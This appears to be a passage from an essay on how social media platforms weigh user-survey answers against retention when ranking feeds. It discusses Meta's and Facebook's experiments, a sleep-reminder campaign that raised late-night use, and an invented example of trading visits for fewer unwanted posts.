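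The question about interests is the same one that Meta uses for True Interest. A single answer to it barely helped predict who would come back the next day, yet Meta reports that ranking by predicted answers improved retention. The two findings are compatible because one answer concerns one video, while a new ranking changes everything a person sees. But a company that chose survey questions by how well single answers predict return visits could easily have rejected this question.

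### Choosing surveys by their effect on retention

A platform can add survey answers to its ranking score without changing the goal of the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which platforms pursue a goal.

| Level | Decision | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | Which items to show a user first | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |
| Launch | Whether to release a change after a test of one or two weeks | Clicks, views, quality |
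| Holdback | Whether a team's changes have worked over 6 to 12 months | Views, daily users, quality |
| Company | Whether the business is doing well | Daily users, revenue, quality |

Predicted survey answers belong in the first row. Whether they stay in the ranking score depends on decisions in the other three rows, where companies mostly count views, users and money. Companies also measure quality there, but usually by something like how often people see posts that break the rules, not by whether people are glad of the time they spent.

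A company might test three surveys. Ranking by the first makes people happier with their time and brings them back more often. Ranking by the second makes them happier still, but they visit less. Ranking by the third only increases visits. If the company requires every change to raise retention, it will launch the first and third and drop the second. It can then report that every survey it uses goes with higher retention. Published successes are therefore hard to interpret, because we would see the same pattern whether satisfaction and retention naturally went together or companies had discarded the surveys for which they didn't.

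Some evidence suggests that companies find such conflicts, or at least surveys that don't help. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but that other models did not. The result depended on the wording, whether retention meant views or visits, and the time period. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question at the time. Meta and Kuaishou have since published live tests, though the ones with a stated length lasted only 14 and 7 days.

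Companies also choose survey questions for reasons other than retention. Workshop participants described trying different wordings until the answers matched their existing quality measures. A company can use a harmless-sounding question chosen this way to justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

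Surveys can still help a platform choose among feeds when those feeds would bring people back about equally often. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content using predictions of whether people would say a post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The objection is that surveys have influence only as long as they don't reduce visits to the platform.

### Is coming back a considered choice?

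Someone could accept all of this and still defend retention. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of the "active choice" to use a platform. The next video in a feed may start by itself, but a person has to open the app. In the model of the guest who ate all the potato chips, the deliberate system makes that decision, and some methods infer hidden value from the timing of return visits. On this view, when a platform keeps the surveys that raise retention, it lets people's more careful choices overrule their less careful ones.

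But people may also come back out of habit. One way to compare the explanations is to see what predicts a return. If people return because yesterday's visit was worthwhile, their opinion of what they saw should help predict whether they come back. If they return out of habit, how much they used the app should predict it, and their opinions should add little.

The Retentive Relevance results fit the habit explanation better. That day's activity was the most important predictor of whether people came back, and knowing whether they had found a video worth their time did not improve the prediction. Perhaps no opinion of one video could have helped much, since it is a small part of a day's viewing, but the question that did help was also about one video. Unlike the others, it asked people to forecast their own behavior.

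The argument for retention is stronger for people who haven't formed a habit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* examines what infrequent users of a platform did just before a lasting rise in use. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content both predicted the rise. Several shallower signals predicted less use once the analysis accounted for how many items people had seen. The predictions were only moderately accurate, but they suggest that occasional users come back more when they find something they want to keep.

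Stated intentions also seem to be more informative for infrequent users. Adding the question about coming back raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.70 for people with little history on Meta's platform, compared with a rise of 0.03 for all users. But the share of correct predictions rose by 3 points for people with little history and by 5 for all users, so the evidence is mixed. Return visits are probably the best guide to what people value when they use an app only now and then. However, most visits come from frequent users, who are more likely to return out of habit.

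Counting how many people come at least once a month, instead of how often they come, would reduce the influence of frequent users, though this number changes much more slowly. Companies also don't always separate whether people return from how long they stay. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper on Pinterest, lists increases in time in the app and in sessions longer than five minutes as gains in retention. Both rose by about 0.4%, while the number of active users rose by only 0.1%.

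An experiment on a large short-video platform shows that an intervention meant to reduce use can increase it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

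The researchers' explanation is that the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. When these users responded to the sleep reminders, the recommender detected their interest and kept showing them related videos. The campaign may have accidentally improved the feed, as a defender of retention could argue, and that would explain why people kept using the app more. But somebody who enjoys the new videos may still want to be asleep at three in the morning. Luo and colleagues measured what people watched, not whether they were glad to have stayed up, and a platform that judged the campaign by use alone would have called it a success.

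### The "bad for the world" test

Companies seldom publish changes that reduce visits, so there is little public evidence of what they do when survey results and retention conflict. The best-documented case comes from a leak. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported on experiments that Facebook's engineers and data scientists called "P(Bad for the World)", meaning the probability that a user would call a post bad for the world.

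Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad. It trained a model to predict these answers and lowered the ranking of posts that the model predicted users would call bad. People then saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". Facebook then tested a weaker penalty on a larger set of posts. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had, but it didn't reduce their visits or the time they spent, and Facebook approved it.

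A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that their sources had no power over such decisions. The first statement is compatible with the leaked summary, since the company could have considered other factors and still chosen between two versions by their effect on visits.

The case is good evidence that Facebook weakened a survey-based ranking because visits fell, but weaker evidence that it overruled what people wanted for themselves. A person can think a post is bad for the world and still want to read it, perhaps to know what her neighbors believe. If Facebook had asked people whether they were glad to have seen each post, some posts rated bad for the world might have scored well.

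It is also unclear whether visits would have stayed lower. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy, watch time fell at first and later recovered. The entrepreneur Roddy Lindsay argued in an opinion piece for The Information that training algorithms on surveys had enormous promise if Facebook would accept a short-term loss. Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix that this case is hard to make inside a company because the loss shows up in this month's figures, while nobody knows in advance which changes will help in two years.

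### What a platform can do when the signals conflict

A platform can choose how strongly to apply predictions from a survey, not just whether to apply them. In an invented example, a platform demotes posts that people say they don't want, with a strength *s* between 0 and 1. At full strength, people see 20% fewer of these posts. Mild demotion makes the feed more pleasant and brings people back, but strong demotion removes quarrels that kept them checking for replies. The percentage change in visits is 0.4*s* − 0.8*s*².

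| Rule the platform follows | Strength | Change in visits | Change in unwanted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get as many visits as possible | 0.25 | +0.05% | −5% |
| Go as far as possible without losing visits | 0.5 | 0 | −10% |
| Follow the survey fully | 1 | −0.4% | −20% |

Under the first rule, the survey only helps the platform get more visits. Under the second, the survey has some influence of its own, because the platform gives up the extra 0.05% to remove more of what people don't want. Facebook's approved version in 2020 looks like the second rule, as does YouTube's test if its guardrails included visits. A company could also accept losing one visit in a thousand for a better feed, which would let it raise the strength to about 0.68 and remove nearly 14% of the unwanted posts.

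Any such rule needs a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on visits, and companies lack one for practical reasons. Two platforms at the workshop used general satisfaction surveys to evaluate changes, and they agreed that most ranking changes have effects too small for these surveys to detect. Even Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions", one of its largest changes, raised the number of people who reported the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%. Visits are easier to measure, so a careful team may rely on them without believing they matter most.

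Companies could make better use of the surveys they have. Meta trained True Interest on answers to one survey question and then counted answers to the same question as a sign of success. It could instead judge the result by a different question, such as whether people were glad the next day about the time they had spent. Cunningham and colleagues mention surveys about a person's last visit as a useful compromise between questions about single posts, which miss the effect of a whole evening, and questions about general satisfaction, whose answers hardly change.

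This would also help address the assumption in the table above that losing a visit is always bad. Fewer visits usually hurt the company because it shows fewer ads, but nearly half of British social media users say they want to cut down. If a new ranking leads some of them to open the app less and they later say they are pleased, their survey answers are consistent with their behavior, and the change is a failure only by the company's target.
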